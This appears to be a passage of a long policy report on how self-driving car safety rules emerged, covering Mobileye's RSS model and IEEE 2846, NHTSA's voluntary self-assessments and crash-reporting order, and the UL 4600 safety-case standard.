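The formula's inputs are also uncertain. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) finds that variable road and vehicle conditions make it hard to guarantee safety without making the car too cautious to be useful. In the example above, a car that expects to brake at 4 m/s² keeps a gap of 83 m. If it then crosses a slippery patch where it can brake at only 2 m/s², while the car ahead is on dry road, it needs about 207 m and may crash even though it followed the rule. A company could assume a slippery patch at all times, but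 the car would then leave enormous gaps that other drivers would fill.

Shashua replied to the critics in November 2017. He said it was a misunderstanding to think RSS was meant to make manufacturers immune. The model doesn't let a car hit someone just because it has a green light, and it lets the car break a traffic law, such as by crossing a solid line, to escape a collision. It doesn't let the car choose a milder crash to avoid a worse one, because the car cannot have all the information that matters, such as whether there is a baby in the back seat. If society wanted to allow such choices, Shashua wrote, the model could add "blame transitivity", under which whoever started the chain of events is to blame for all of it.

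He also challenged critics to find an accident in which RSS would assign blame contrary to common sense. Mobileye had gone through 37 crash scenarios from an NHTSA study, covering 99.4% of about six million crashes, and had found none. This is a good answer to the objection that the model blames the wrong party in familiar crashes. Koopman, however, was worried that odd but blameless driving by machines would cause crashes that human drivers would not have had with each other, and a catalogue of past human crashes contains few of those.

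### How the model spread

Intel and Mobileye wanted others to use RSS, so they published the mathematics, and a C++ library made the model easier to put into software. According to Mobileye, the Chinese company Baidu showed the first open-source implementation in early 2019. The French supplier Valeo agreed to collaborate on safety standards, and an Arizona research institute proposed measures of a car's safety that drew on the model.

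In the same year, Intel and ten other companies, including BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen, published *Safety First for Automated Driving*. The paper covered the safety of the whole vehicle and included RSS in the part about planning the drive. ISO then adopted the paper as a technical report, ISO/TR 4804. An ISO technical report gives information and sets no requirements, although Mobileye said it was widely seen as a first step toward a standard.

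A Chinese standard kept more of RSS's content. The China ITS Industry Alliance, an industry body for intelligent transport, approved standard 0116-2019, on safety in automated vehicles' decisions. Mobileye says the standard bases its definitions of the minimum safe distance, the dangerous situation and the proper response on RSS. News coverage credited the plan to China's transport ministry, which would have made it sound more like law than it is.

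In March 2019 a competitor, the chipmaker Nvidia, released its own mathematical model, the Safety Force Field (SFF). In *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field*, Nistér, Lee and colleagues (2019) promised that a car using SFF would not contribute to an unsafe situation, and that there would be no collisions if everyone on the road had the same guarantee. Mobileye had said much the same about RSS two years earlier.

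Within days Shashua accused Nvidia of copying. Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019) matched RSS's "proper response" with SFF's "safety procedure", "dangerous situation" with "unsafe situation", "danger threshold" with "critical moment", and "response time" with "reaction time". Shashua added that Nvidia had approached Mobileye in 2018 about working together on safety and then backed out. He also complained that SFF would be hard to evaluate because it left its safety procedure largely unspecified.

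Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered the next day that Shashua was "wrong in this matter". Baumer (2019) reported in *Nvidia and Mobileye Have the Same Goal, Different Approaches, Says Nvidia CEO* that Huang said both companies used mathematics to keep cars from causing accidents, but by different methods, and that the industry should encourage new ideas instead of trying to stop them. Nvidia says its model handles places with no lane markings, such as car parks, especially well. The similarities do not settle who was right, because any model built on stopping distances needs a reaction time and a limit on braking, and two teams could arrive at these separately.

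Shashua wrote that the safety of automated vehicles should not be proprietary, then ended his attack by saying that Mobileye had obtained intellectual property rights to protect its investment in RSS. Competitors could read the mathematics for free, but if a standard had made the RSS formula compulsory, they might have needed a licence from Mobileye, or at least legal advice on whether they needed one.

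### What the IEEE working group kept

IEEE approved the project in late 2019, with Weast in charge of the working group. Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS* reported that the group planned to develop a rules-based mathematical model, with settings that local governments could adjust and a test of whether a car conformed. The group hoped to publish a first version within a year.

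The aim soon became more modest. The group first met in January 2020, under the name "Formal Model for Safety Considerations in Automated Vehicle Decision Making". By June, the planned scope was a minimum set of assumptions, ways of verifying conformance, and one example model (IEEE, 2020). Weast now had a vice chair from Waymo and a secretary from Uber, and one task force was reviewing RSS alongside SFF, Rulebooks, and other models. At the end of the year, the draft still had a section on the attributes of "suitable" models (IEEE, 2021). The final scope changed these to attributes "common to contributed" models and moved them, along with the verification methods, to the informative part of the standard, which is not binding. It also dropped the single example model, and a later white paper showed how several companies' models could use the assumptions (IEEE, 2023).

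The binding part of the standard gives few instructions. IEEE (2022) presented seven traffic scenarios, including following another vehicle, passing a pedestrian who is walking alongside, and approaching a junction with a blocked view. For each scenario, the standard lists the properties of other road users that a developer must make assumptions about. For example, the developer must assume a maximum for how hard a vehicle ahead will brake, but the standard doesn't say what that maximum is. Assumptions must cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which means behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence.

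| Element | RSS | IEEE 2846-2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions about other road users | The basis of every rule | Survived; a developer must consider a minimum set in each scenario |
| Safe-distance formula | Defined | Not required; a developer may use RSS or another model |
| Parameter values | Left for regulators to fix | None |
| Proper response | Defined for each dangerous situation | Only an informative attribute of the models reviewed |
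| Blame | Assigned by rule | No rule; an informative attribute separates the "initiator" of a situation from the "responder" |
| Sensing errors | Part of the paper's wider design | Out of scope |
| Promise | No crash for which the car is to blame, if the assumptions hold | No guarantee that the overall system is safe |
| Test | Algorithms that check the car's choices | Suggested methods, with no pass mark |

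Mobileye's influence shows most clearly in the standard's concepts. Like RSS, Weast's group described safe driving as a matter of reasonable assumptions about others, and it kept the Greek letter ρ for response time. Parts of its list of common attributes, which includes proper responses, hazardous situations and emergency manoeuvres, read like a summary of the Mobileye paper. But Waymo, Nvidia or anyone else could meet the binding part of the standard without adopting RSS, so a patent on the RSS formula probably gives Mobileye little hold over companies that follow the standard.

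The missing numbers can greatly change the gap a car keeps. If two developers' cars both brake at 6 m/s², with the other values as in the earlier example, a developer that assumes the car ahead will brake no harder than 6 m/s² keeps a gap of 23 m, while one that assumes 10 m/s² keeps 53 m. Both have considered the required assumption. An examiner could object that cars sometimes brake harder than 6 m/s², and the definition of "reasonably foreseeable" gives that objection some support, but the standard doesn't appoint anyone to examine the developers' choices.

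Published research would not narrow the choice much either. The group's companion review of 30 technical documents found pedestrian speeds ranging from an average of 1.5 m/s at a crosswalk to a maximum of 12.4 m/s for a running jaywalker.

Regulators had already set two such values, the only ones then in regulation according to the same IEEE presentation. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping treats braking by the system at more than 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, and a German rule lets a system assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². Weast, interviewed for IEEE's *Driving Responsible Advancement of Automated Vehicles*, compared the missing values to speed limits, which governments set to reflect acceptable risk. He said the group's next step was to work with regulators on those values.

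In the same interview, he said that consumers would not need to evaluate safety when choosing an automated vehicle, because they could trust it to be consistent across brands. A standard that permits both 23 m and 53 m cannot ensure that consistency. If buyers believed him, the standard could even weaken competition on safety.

The voting is one likely reason so much of RSS dropped out. About 30 organisations belonged to the working group, with one vote each, according to Fierce Sensors' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*. They included Ford, Uber, Waymo, Zoox, Qualcomm and Nvidia, and several had safety models or designs of their own. At IEEE's 75% threshold, eight reasoned votes against in a ballot of 30 organisations could have blocked the standard. Weast said that every member of the working group approved the final version. They were unlikely to all accept a text containing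 one member's formula, especially after the public quarrel with Nvidia.

Mobileye may not have minded much. It had always said that governments should set the numbers, and the project had promised from the start to be technology-neutral. A standard based on its approach to safety, without the risk of losing a vote on the formula, might have seemed a decent result. But Intel had planned in 2019 for a mathematical model and a conformance test, and the group produced neither. Even though an Intel executive chaired the group, competitors with votes could remove the parts that would have bound them to Mobileye's design.

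IEEE 2846 is weak when judged as a rigorous rule. It is easier to test than a vague promise to drive safely, because a developer can fail it by ignoring one of the listed assumptions. But nobody outside the company has to check, and failure has no consequence unless a customer or government imposes one.

### Later versions and current use

IEEE's board approved the standard in March 2022 and published it in April (IEEE, 2022). Weast stepped down as chair soon afterwards for a new position at Intel. By January 2023, people from Uber, Waymo and Zoox held the three offices, and employees of Waymo and the Japanese supplier Denso led the two new projects (IEEE, 2023). Within a year of publication, companies that might operate robotaxis had taken over leadership from the company that proposed the original model.

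The first of those projects produced a recommended practice, IEEE 3321-2024, on how to apply the assumptions in development and testing. It includes ways of identifying and validating values, which partly fills the largest gap in the standard, though its guidance is not binding. The other produced an amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, that adds scenarios such as merging lanes and vehicles changing lanes. As planned, it prescribed no behaviour for the self-driving car in any of them. Both documents took longer than the group had expected. IEEE's *WG*, the working group's web page, includes a statement for the standard, the amendment and the recommended practice that they do not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

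RSS is easier to find in use than IEEE 2846. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye Subject Matter Expert* (2025) lists the RSS driving policy among the components of SuperVision, Mobileye's system for hands-free driving under the driver's supervision. Several robotaxi developers helped write the IEEE documents and presumably find them useful, but taking part in a working group does not show that a company's cars comply. Weast said in 2022 that the group had presented the standard to NHTSA, the United Nations body that writes vehicle regulations, and Chinese officials. American regulators have not yet supplied the values he hoped for.

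Mobileye has meanwhile changed its own position. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) sets two requirements for a self-driving system. It should go at least as long between failures as human drivers do, and it should eliminate unreasonable risk, with the company stating openly what it counts as unreasonable. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua still argue that statistics alone are not enough, because human averages include drunk and distracted drivers. But the first requirement is statistical, and in 2017 they had called the attempt to guarantee safety by mileage "naive at best". They have also lowered the target from a thousandfold improvement to parity with human drivers. A company can realistically gather enough miles to test for parity, and a car that crashes too often would fail that test even if each crash, judged individually, were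 someone else's fault.

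## Why did voluntary safety self-assessments spread without becoming strict?

NHTSA invited developers to complete a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA) but did not require it. The VSSA therefore had no binding parts to remove, unlike Mobileye's model, which lost its binding parts when competitors revised it in committee. By late 2024, a little under half of the developers that the agency could identify had completed a VSSA, and nobody graded the reports.

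### Twelve elements and no pass mark

The federal government first asked developers for self-assessments in September 2016, in a policy that listed 15 areas to cover. Responding was voluntary, but then-Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx was considering a mandate, according to *Few Carmakers Submit Self-Driving Car Safety Reports* (Laing, 2018). A year later, the Trump administration replaced the policy with NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, which has 12 elements and drops privacy, ethical considerations and registration.

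The elements are system safety, the conditions the car can handle (its "operational design domain"), detecting and responding to objects, fallback when something goes wrong, validation methods, the human-machine interface, cybersecurity, crashworthiness, behaviour after a crash, data recording, consumer education, and compliance with the law. For each, NHTSA encourages a company to state either that it considered the element during development or that it does not apply. The agency set no measurements or deadline. It does not approve the reports, and a company can put cars on the road without writing one.

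NHTSA said it chose elements it believed "represent the consensus across the industry", so the template began close to what companies already accepted. The agency also strongly urged states not to write the guidance into law, because conflicting rules could slow deployment. The federal government had no plans to require the reports itself, so this advice discouraged the most likely route to a stricter version.

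States that require a permit for self-driving cars review a company's voluntary safety self-assessment (VSSA) before issuing one, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, a 2025 filing that justifies the programme's paperwork. This gives developers a practical reason to publish. NHTSA estimates that a VSSA takes 600 hours of work, worth about $70,600. That is too little to burden a competitor, so the theory of raising rivals' costs does not explain why the reports spread. NHTSA expects about four new reports a year and allows its staff an hour to read each one, at a total annual cost to the federal government of $256.24.

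### Who published and who did not

| Date | Companies that had published | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | 1 (Waymo) | 49 companies with permits to test in California |
| September 2018 | 3 (Waymo, GM and Ford) | 55 companies with California permits |
| June 2019 | 16 | |
| October 2024 | 27 | 59 developers on a list NHTSA compiled |
| August 2026 | 35, of which 26 still had a working link | |

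In 2018, Laing asked the carmakers that had not published self-assessments about their plans. Honda said it had "no plan to submit a self-assessment in the near future". Hyundai said it would not release anything at that point, and Toyota said it would keep exploring the idea. Fiat Chrysler said only that it would communicate with NHTSA "accordingly". Volkswagen, which was doing most of its testing in Germany, said it would publish when the time was right, and later did.

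This norm was weak, if a norm means that firms without the practice have to explain themselves. Reporters did ask, but Honda could decline without giving a reason. In August 2026, NHTSA's public index, *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*, still did not list Honda, Toyota or Hyundai under their own names, although it did list Motional, which Hyundai controls. Tesla has never appeared there. Of the 26 companies with working links, only Ford, GM, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen are established carmakers. Most of the others are younger firms that are developing robotaxis, shuttles or trucks and have more need to impress state officials and investors.

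NHTSA removed nine companies' links because they no longer worked. Several of these companies, including Argo AI and Starsky Robotics, have closed, and Uber and Lyft sold their self-driving divisions. Robomart's report is gone from the index even though, in July 2026, the agency was reviewing the company's application for an exemption for a low-speed vehicle with no human driver on board.

The surviving reports may be out of date. NHTSA expected companies to revise them over time, but its 2025 filing said it knew of no company that had updated its full VSSA, although two had added an appendix. The filing's own figures cast some doubt on this. It dates only two reports to 2018 or 2019, while the agency had counted 16 by mid-2019. Some companies had probably replaced an early report with a later one, but either way, the agency was not following the changes closely.

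### What a reader could check

Some elements are easier to check than others. If a company says that its cars drive only in dry weather, a phone video of one driving in the rain disproves the claim. Federal standards with real tests cover part of crashworthiness. Outsiders can learn very little about cybersecurity or data recording until something goes wrong.

The first three reports were 33 to 44 pages long. The table includes one statement from each, as Laing quoted it, and two statements about fallback from reports that NHTSA did not name. The agency's Dee Williams presented the fallback statements as examples of what companies were disclosing.

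| Statement | What an outsider could check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo conducts "extensive testing" on public roads, on a closed course and in simulation | That its cars are on public roads | What counts as passing, and how often the cars failed |
| Ford has a two-person team in every test vehicle | The number of people in the car | How well Ford trains and supervises them |
| GM will keep human testers in its cars until the cars are capable of "safe, fully driverless operation" | When the testers disappear | How GM decides that a car is capable |
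| After a critical fault, the car turns on its hazard lights, sounds its horn, holds its steering and slows at a constant rate | The lights and horn, if someone sees it happen | How hard the car brakes, and how often this happens |
| After a malfunction, the car slows down or pulls over and stops, "as appropriate" | Almost nothing | Which faults lead to which response |

The description of the car that holds its steering is by far the most useful of the five, because a reader can find a problem with it. A car that keeps its wheels in their last position as it enters or leaves a bend will drift out of its lane. The company may have an answer, but an engineer or a state official would at least know what to ask. The phrase "as appropriate" gives them nothing to question, yet it satisfies the template equally well.

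Williams (2019), in *Perspective on Voluntary Safety Self-Assessments*, noted that some companies took a basic approach while others discussed each element at length. Such variation is unsurprising when extra detail earns no official credit and gives critics more material.

### The argument over flexibility

Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, complained about the reports from the start. John Simpson, who ran its privacy and technology project, said in *Companies’ Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments* that Waymo's report read "more like a marketing brochure than a detailed safety assessment", though he gave Waymo credit for publishing something. By September 2018 two more reports had come out, and Simpson told Laing that they had the same fault because no real standards governed their contents. He said there would be 55 reports instead of three if the voluntary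 programme were working.

NHTSA's deputy administrator, Heidi King, defended the voluntary approach, saying that "a need to regulate hasn't been demonstrated". The agency also argued that developers were too varied for a rigid template, and that companies could explain their approach without giving away intellectual property. Auto Innovators, the carmakers' trade association, supported guidance and voluntary reporting, and agreed with NHTSA that the technology was too early in its development for some decisions.

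This was a reasonable argument in 2017. Nobody had a good test for a self-driving car, and a poor measure, such as a count of disengagements, can do harm. Years later, the Congressional Research Service still described "a lack of consensus on the evaluation criteria". But NHTSA could have let each company choose its own measure and still asked for the results. A company that preferred simulation to road mileage, for example, could have reported how many simulated emergencies its car failed. Some useful disclosures also posed no threat to trade secrets. California already required companies to report crashes within ten days and disengagements once a year.

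The Trump administration also said that it had no power to make the reports compulsory, though Congress could have granted it. In 2018 a Senate bill would have required safety evaluations within 90 days of enactment, and a bill that had passed the House would have given the transportation department two years to write a mandate. Both bills would also have benefited the industry by letting each carmaker sell tens of thousands of self-driving cars a year, but neither became law.

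In June 2020 NHTSA started another voluntary scheme, the AV TEST Initiative, for sharing information about road tests. Fiat Chrysler and Toyota joined, although neither had published a VSSA. The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, called the information "table scraps", according to *FCA, Toyota Among Automakers to Share Some Self-Driving Testing Information*. James Owens, then NHTSA's deputy administrator, replied that the scheme "encourages everybody to up their game". Owens was making the race-to-the-top argument, but the VSSAs had done little to help the public tell careful companies from careless ones.

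### The Tempe crash

An Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg on the night of March 18, 2018, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and the operator, who should have been watching the road, was looking at a phone. Uber had switched from two operators per car to one some months earlier. It had not published a VSSA when the crash happened. It had published one by June 2019, but that report is now among the nine with dead links.

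The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but cannot write rules, reported in November 2019 that the operator's distraction was the probable cause of the crash. It also found that Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators had contributed. It advised NHTSA to require self-assessments from companies that test on public roads, evaluate those assessments continually, and decide whether each was adequate.

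The second piece of advice probably mattered more. The 12 elements mostly concern the design of the automated system and have little to do with supervising the people who test it. The closest item is a suggestion, under the human-machine interface, that companies consider whether to monitor a driver's attention. Even if reports had been compulsory, Uber could have covered every element and left out the weakness that the NTSB later identified. A reviewer with the power to reject the report might have asked how Uber supervised its operators.

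NHTSA did neither. When it sought to renew the programme in October 2024, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, commented that "simply extending the collection period is insufficient". The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, was pleased that the VSSAs would continue, but wanted companies to describe how they would publish data on crashes and how much their cars drive. Outsiders could then test the companies' safety claims.

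NHTSA replied to both that the VSSA is based on the 2017 guidance, which is voluntary, and that the agency was not revising it. But NHTSA wrote that guidance, and its reply gave no reason not to revise it. NHTSA also said, more persuasively, that it and others were still researching how to judge an automated system's performance objectively. Without an agreed test, federal approval might have reassured the public more than it should.

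### Compulsory crash reports

In 2021, NHTSA used its existing enforcement powers to order companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and some driver-assistance systems. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) says the agency had previously learned of such crashes haphazardly, from the news, the police or companies that chose to report them. The Center for Auto Safety (2021), which had petitioned in 2018 for mandatory safety assessments, called the order "an excellent initial approach".

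| | VSSA | Crash-reporting order |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Any developer that wants to | Every company that the order names |
| What it discloses | A company's account of its own safety work | Crashes, within a fixed time |
| Who follows up | Nobody is obliged to | NHTSA's investigators |
| Can a company fail? | No | Yes, by not reporting |

The order covers Tesla, which never published a VSSA. From mid-June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance. Its follow-up with companies between June 2025 and July 2026 contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. The agency also publishes the crash reports, so outsiders can look for patterns. In its account of the VSSAs, NHTSA mentions no investigations or recalls and says only that staff use them as a basis for research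 meetings with companies.

These reports have limits too. The figure of 517 crashes, about 80 a month, does not show whether the cars are safer than human drivers, because the order does not require companies to report how far their cars drive. The Insurance Institute had wanted the VSSA to fill that gap. The order also sets no limit on how many crashes are acceptable. In April 2025, NHTSA narrowed the order. Companies no longer have to report some types of crash in which the automation was unlikely to have played much part, file duplicate reports, or file monthly reports when they had no crashes. They must still report most of the crashes they had to report before, and the agency is preparing a regulation to make the system permanent.

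The order also weakens the claim that NHTSA was powerless, because it shows that the agency could compel disclosure about self-driving cars without a new law, at least about possible defects. It is unclear whether the same authority would have covered companies' safety plans, and the agency chose not to test it.

### The 2026 plans

On September 3, 2026, the U.S. Department of Transportation released *America Leads* (2026), a national strategy for automated vehicles that covers fiscal years 2026 to 2030 and imposes no obligations. Fischer (2026), in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, describes two plans in the strategy that bear on the VSSA: a successor to the 2017 guidance, and the first federal standards for how well an automated system must drive.

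The successor guidance will again be voluntary, but it could have a stronger effect. Its planned topics include safety management systems (a company's procedures for finding and controlling risks), remote assistance, software updates and dealing with emergency responders. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, suggests that the guidance could indicate what the agency considers an unreasonable risk, and so influence its investigations and enforcement. A company that ignored the guidance might then face a recall, whereas ignoring the VSSA carried no such risk. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, has called for mandatory safety management systems and national data-sharing in a letter that Holland & Knight (2026) quotes.

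A performance standard would be a bigger change. By law, a federal vehicle safety standard must be practicable, meet a safety need and be stated in objective terms, so a car could fail it. NHTSA announced in March 2026 that it was starting work on one. The Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda scheduled the first formal notice, which only invites comments, for October. A proposed rule and a final rule would have to follow. The agenda lists the project as "deregulatory" on the grounds that developers now face differing state rules and a uniform national method would encourage them to deploy. A standard written mainly to encourage deployment could be demanding, or it could set a low bar that lets companies into every state.

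The performance standards may depend heavily on who supplies the data for them. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, NHTSA announced A2SCEND, a three-year, $5 million consortium that will gather this data. It is run with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, an affiliate of the engineering society SAE International. The announcement describes the participants only as "experts" and does not name any company, university or safety group among them.

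The same SAE affiliate already runs another group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), whose membership is public. In November 2023, AVSC had nine company members: Aurora, GM and its Cruise subsidiary, Lyft, Motional, Torc, Uber, Volkswagen, Waymo and Zoox. All nine appear on NHTSA's VSSA index, though the links for Lyft and Uber are dead. In *Who We Are*, AVSC promises "a unified industry voice for ADS safety". When the group began in 2019, a Ford executive said its aim was to speed up standards "that can lead to rule making", according to Insurance Journal (2019). AVSC has since published a best practice on remote assistance, one of the topics planned for NHTSA's new guidance.

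A2SCEND's membership may differ from AVSC's, but if it is similar, the companies that must pass the test will supply the data behind it. Excluding them would make little sense because they have the most relevant data, but researchers and safety groups would need enough access to notice if the companies left out situations their cars handle badly. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a coalition that lobbies for stricter rules, has already argued that the consortium must not replace binding requirements made through ordinary rulemaking, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. The public could comment on a proposed standard during ordinary rulemaking, but by then the consortium may have spent years deciding what to measure.

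## Who wrote UL 4600, and what does it make companies prove?

A company can complete a VSSA by writing that its car will pull over "as appropriate" after a fault. To conform to UL 4600, it would have to explain, with evidence, why that response is safe enough. The standard sets criteria for judging this explanation, called a safety case, and leaves the vehicle's design to the company.

### The draft and the vote

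The project began at an Underwriters Laboratories (UL) event on April 26, 2018, a month after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. Mike Wagner, the chief executive of Edge Case Research, gave a talk there on the state of self-driving development. Deborah Prince, who managed standards at UL, then began discussing a possible standard with him, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Wagner's firm sold tools and services for testing self-driving vehicles and validating their safety, according to The Robot Report. The firm's co-founder Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon professor who had criticised parts of Mobileye's RSS model, became the standard's lead technical contributor.

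A draft existed by March 2019, but Underwriters Laboratories was still forming the panel that would vote on it, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Wired Features Work to Create UL 4600, the Standard for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019). The drafters had therefore decided to build the standard around a safety case before the voters joined. A review draft in October drew hundreds of comments from outsiders. The panel voted on a text dated December 13, and Underwriters Laboratories published the first edition on April 1, 2020. The vast majority of the published text is identical to Underwriters Laboratories' *UL 4600 Voting Version December 2019* (2019), so most of the panel's influence must have come before the ballot.

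In 2019 the drafters argued that external assessment of the safety case was necessary, partly to ensure transparency. The published standard requires an independent assessor but allows that person to be an employee of the company. It is unclear whether panel members insisted on this change or the drafters changed their minds first.

The panel had 31 members at the time of the vote and 32 by October 2020, when another 190 organisations could comment but not vote. FOURIN's *米国、世界初のレベル 4 自律走行車の安全規格* (2020), a Japanese trade report, named 22 of the 32.

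| Type of organisation | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of automated driving and ride services | 4 | Argo AI, Aurora, Azevtec, Uber |
| Carmakers | 1 | Nissan |
| Chipmakers and other suppliers | 5 | Infineon, Intel, NXP, Renesas, Veoneer |
| Engineering software | 1 | Ansys |
| Research institutes | 4 | Beijing Research Institute of Automation for Machinery Industry, KATECH, Mitre, Oak Ridge National Laboratory |
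| Universities | 3 | Nanyang, Waterloo, York |
| Government | 2 | US and Pennsylvania transportation departments |
| Insurers | 1 | AXA XL |
| Safety tools and services | 1 | Edge Case Research |

Mobility Engineering Technology also lists Liberty Mutual, an insurer, and the Center for Auto Safety, the advocacy group that had petitioned for mandatory safety assessments. The group that wrote IEEE 2846 was narrower and consisted mostly of companies with their own designs to protect.

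Whether the membership was balanced depends on how members are grouped. Developers and carmakers make up five of the 22 named members, well under the customary limit of a third, but the total rises to ten, or 45%, if suppliers are counted as part of the same interest. FOURIN classed Edge Case Research as a research institute, although the firm sold services to companies that the standard covers. Waymo was not a member in early 2023, when Prince gave an interview for the Center for Auto Safety's podcast episode *UL 4600*.

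### From claim to evidence

"We're not standardizing the product," Koopman told Mobility Engineering Technology. "We're standardizing the safety case." A company can use cameras or lidar and test mostly in simulation or mostly on roads, but it must state what it claims about the vehicle's safety, why it believes the claim, and what evidence it has.

Suppose a company claims that its car does not hit pedestrians. FOURIN gives three arguments that might support the claim, and three kinds of evidence. The table pairs them and adds questions a sceptical assessor could ask.

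| Argument | Evidence that could support it | Question for the company |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects every type of pedestrian | An analysis of which types of pedestrian the tests covered | Did the tests include wheelchair users and people lying in the road? |
| The car stops for the pedestrians it detects, or steers around them | Results of detection and avoidance tests | Did it also stop in time on a wet road? |
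| The company has found the situations that make pedestrians hard to detect, and has reduced the risk | Data showing that detection became more reliable as testing went on | How many new problems is testing still finding? |

If any of the three arguments fails, the claim may not hold. A car with perfect brakes will still hit a person it does not see, and good average results can hide this kind of failure. Prince recalled one of Koopman's favourite examples, a set of test data that was more than 90% accurate but missed yellow entirely, the colour road workers in Pennsylvania wore. A company that reported only the average would have shown high accuracy for a car that was dangerous to road crews.

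UL 4600 tries to prevent such oversights with long lists of "prompts", which are topics that a safety case should address. The first edition runs to 281 pages, and its prompts cover hazards as unusual as lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads lying on fresh black asphalt. Some prompts describe known pitfalls. The others have four levels:

- **Mandatory:** the company must address the topic.
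- **Required:** the company must address it unless it does not apply. A company whose system uses no machine learning, for example, can say so and move on.
- **Highly recommended:** many of the more specific examples are at this level.
- **Recommended:** the lowest level.

The panel moves prompts between levels as its view of a hazard changes. In the interview, Prince said several had moved up and a few had moved down.

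Koopman has responded to the complaint that all this is too much work. "You only have to do the stuff that matters," he told Mobility Engineering Technology, explaining that the aim is to stop companies from missing something important. Nat Beuse, Uber's head of self-driving safety and a panel member, added that nobody could pick up the document and design a vehicle from it.

### Leaving something out

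A company may decide that its cars will not drive in snow. In a VSSA, it could simply say so. Under UL 4600, a company that excludes a condition must also argue that the exclusion is safe, since a car already on the road could be caught in snow that wasn't forecast.

In the scope of the third edition, UL (2023) gives the example of a company that argues a car caught in unexpected snow can end its trip by stopping in its lane. A stopped car is also a hazard, so the company must show, with evidence, that snow is rare enough where the car operates for the occasional stop to be an acceptable risk. That argument might work in Phoenix but not in Denver. A company that excludes unpaved roads has to explain how it will quickly learn that repaving has removed the lane markings from a road on its map.

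This duty is probably the standard's greatest strength. A reader of an ordinary safety report has to work out what is missing, while a UL 4600 assessor has a list and can ask why the company skipped an item. The company can give a poor reason, but it has to put it in writing, and a court or investigator might read it after a crash.

The lists will never be complete, and UL describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a case where another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, hit the person and stopped. It then lost track of the person and pulled over, dragging them underneath. A safety case could thoroughly address avoiding pedestrians and still omit what the car should do after hitting one.

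Stopping in the lane can also endanger people the company has not considered. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with emergency work. None definitively led to an injury, but a car that stops to protect its passengers may block a fire engine. After publishing the first edition, Prince's committee set up a task group that included emergency responders. The third edition, published in March 2023, added requirements that address what happens after an incident, including the risk that parts of a damaged vehicle switch on while people are working around it.

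### Checking the claim in service

A safety case that is sound at launch can be wrong a year later because the software, the streets or people's behaviour has changed. UL 4600 therefore requires safety performance indicators (SPIs), which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the company must treat the claim as false and respond.

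Suppose the pedestrian argument relies on the car detecting people at least 60 metres away, and the company allows one late detection in 10,000 encounters. That allows five over 50,000 encounters. If the fleet records 12, the indicator has failed, even if every car stopped in time. The company might then reduce the cars' speed, keep them away from certain streets, retrain the software or take the fleet off the road.

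Late detections are a leading indicator because they can reveal trouble before a crash. Crashes are a lagging indicator, and UL 4600 does not let a company rely on lagging indicators alone. This requirement goes further than the federal crash-reporting order, under which the government learns of a weakness only after a collision. But companies must report to the government under the order, while they can keep their SPI data to themselves.

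*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes weaknesses in the method. Three of its four authors worked at Volkswagen companies. A claim can be false while its indicator shows no problem. For instance, a car that never detects a worker in yellow will not record a late detection of that worker. A large safety case also contains more claims than a company can feasibly monitor, and a leading indicator may not give engineers enough warning to act.

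They suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. If a crash happens and none of the indicators lower in the safety case gave a warning, the company knows its set of indicators has a gap. This is sensible, but the company learns of the gap only from the crash.

### The assessor down the corridor

Conforming to UL 4600 involves a self-assessment by the development team and a separate independent assessment. In the first edition, the independent assessor mainly audited the safety case for completeness and traceability, such as checking that each argument had evidence attached. *ANSI/UL 4600 Version 2 (2022)* (2022), a blog post by Koopman, explains that under the second edition, published in March 2022, the assessor examines both the form and the technical substance of the safety case. The assessor must therefore also consider the quality of the evidence.

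The assessor can still work for the company, independently of the developers. Koopman told a Washington State work group in November 2020 that the assessor should not be directly tied to the technology or have an incentive to deploy on time, according to the minutes, Washington State Transportation Commission's *AV Work Group Executive Committee Meeting #8* (2020). That incentive is hard to avoid at a start-up that pays its staff partly in shares, since a delayed launch may hurt the assessor as much as anyone. Koopman encourages companies to use an outside body such as TÜV or Lloyd's Register, but the standard doesn't require it.

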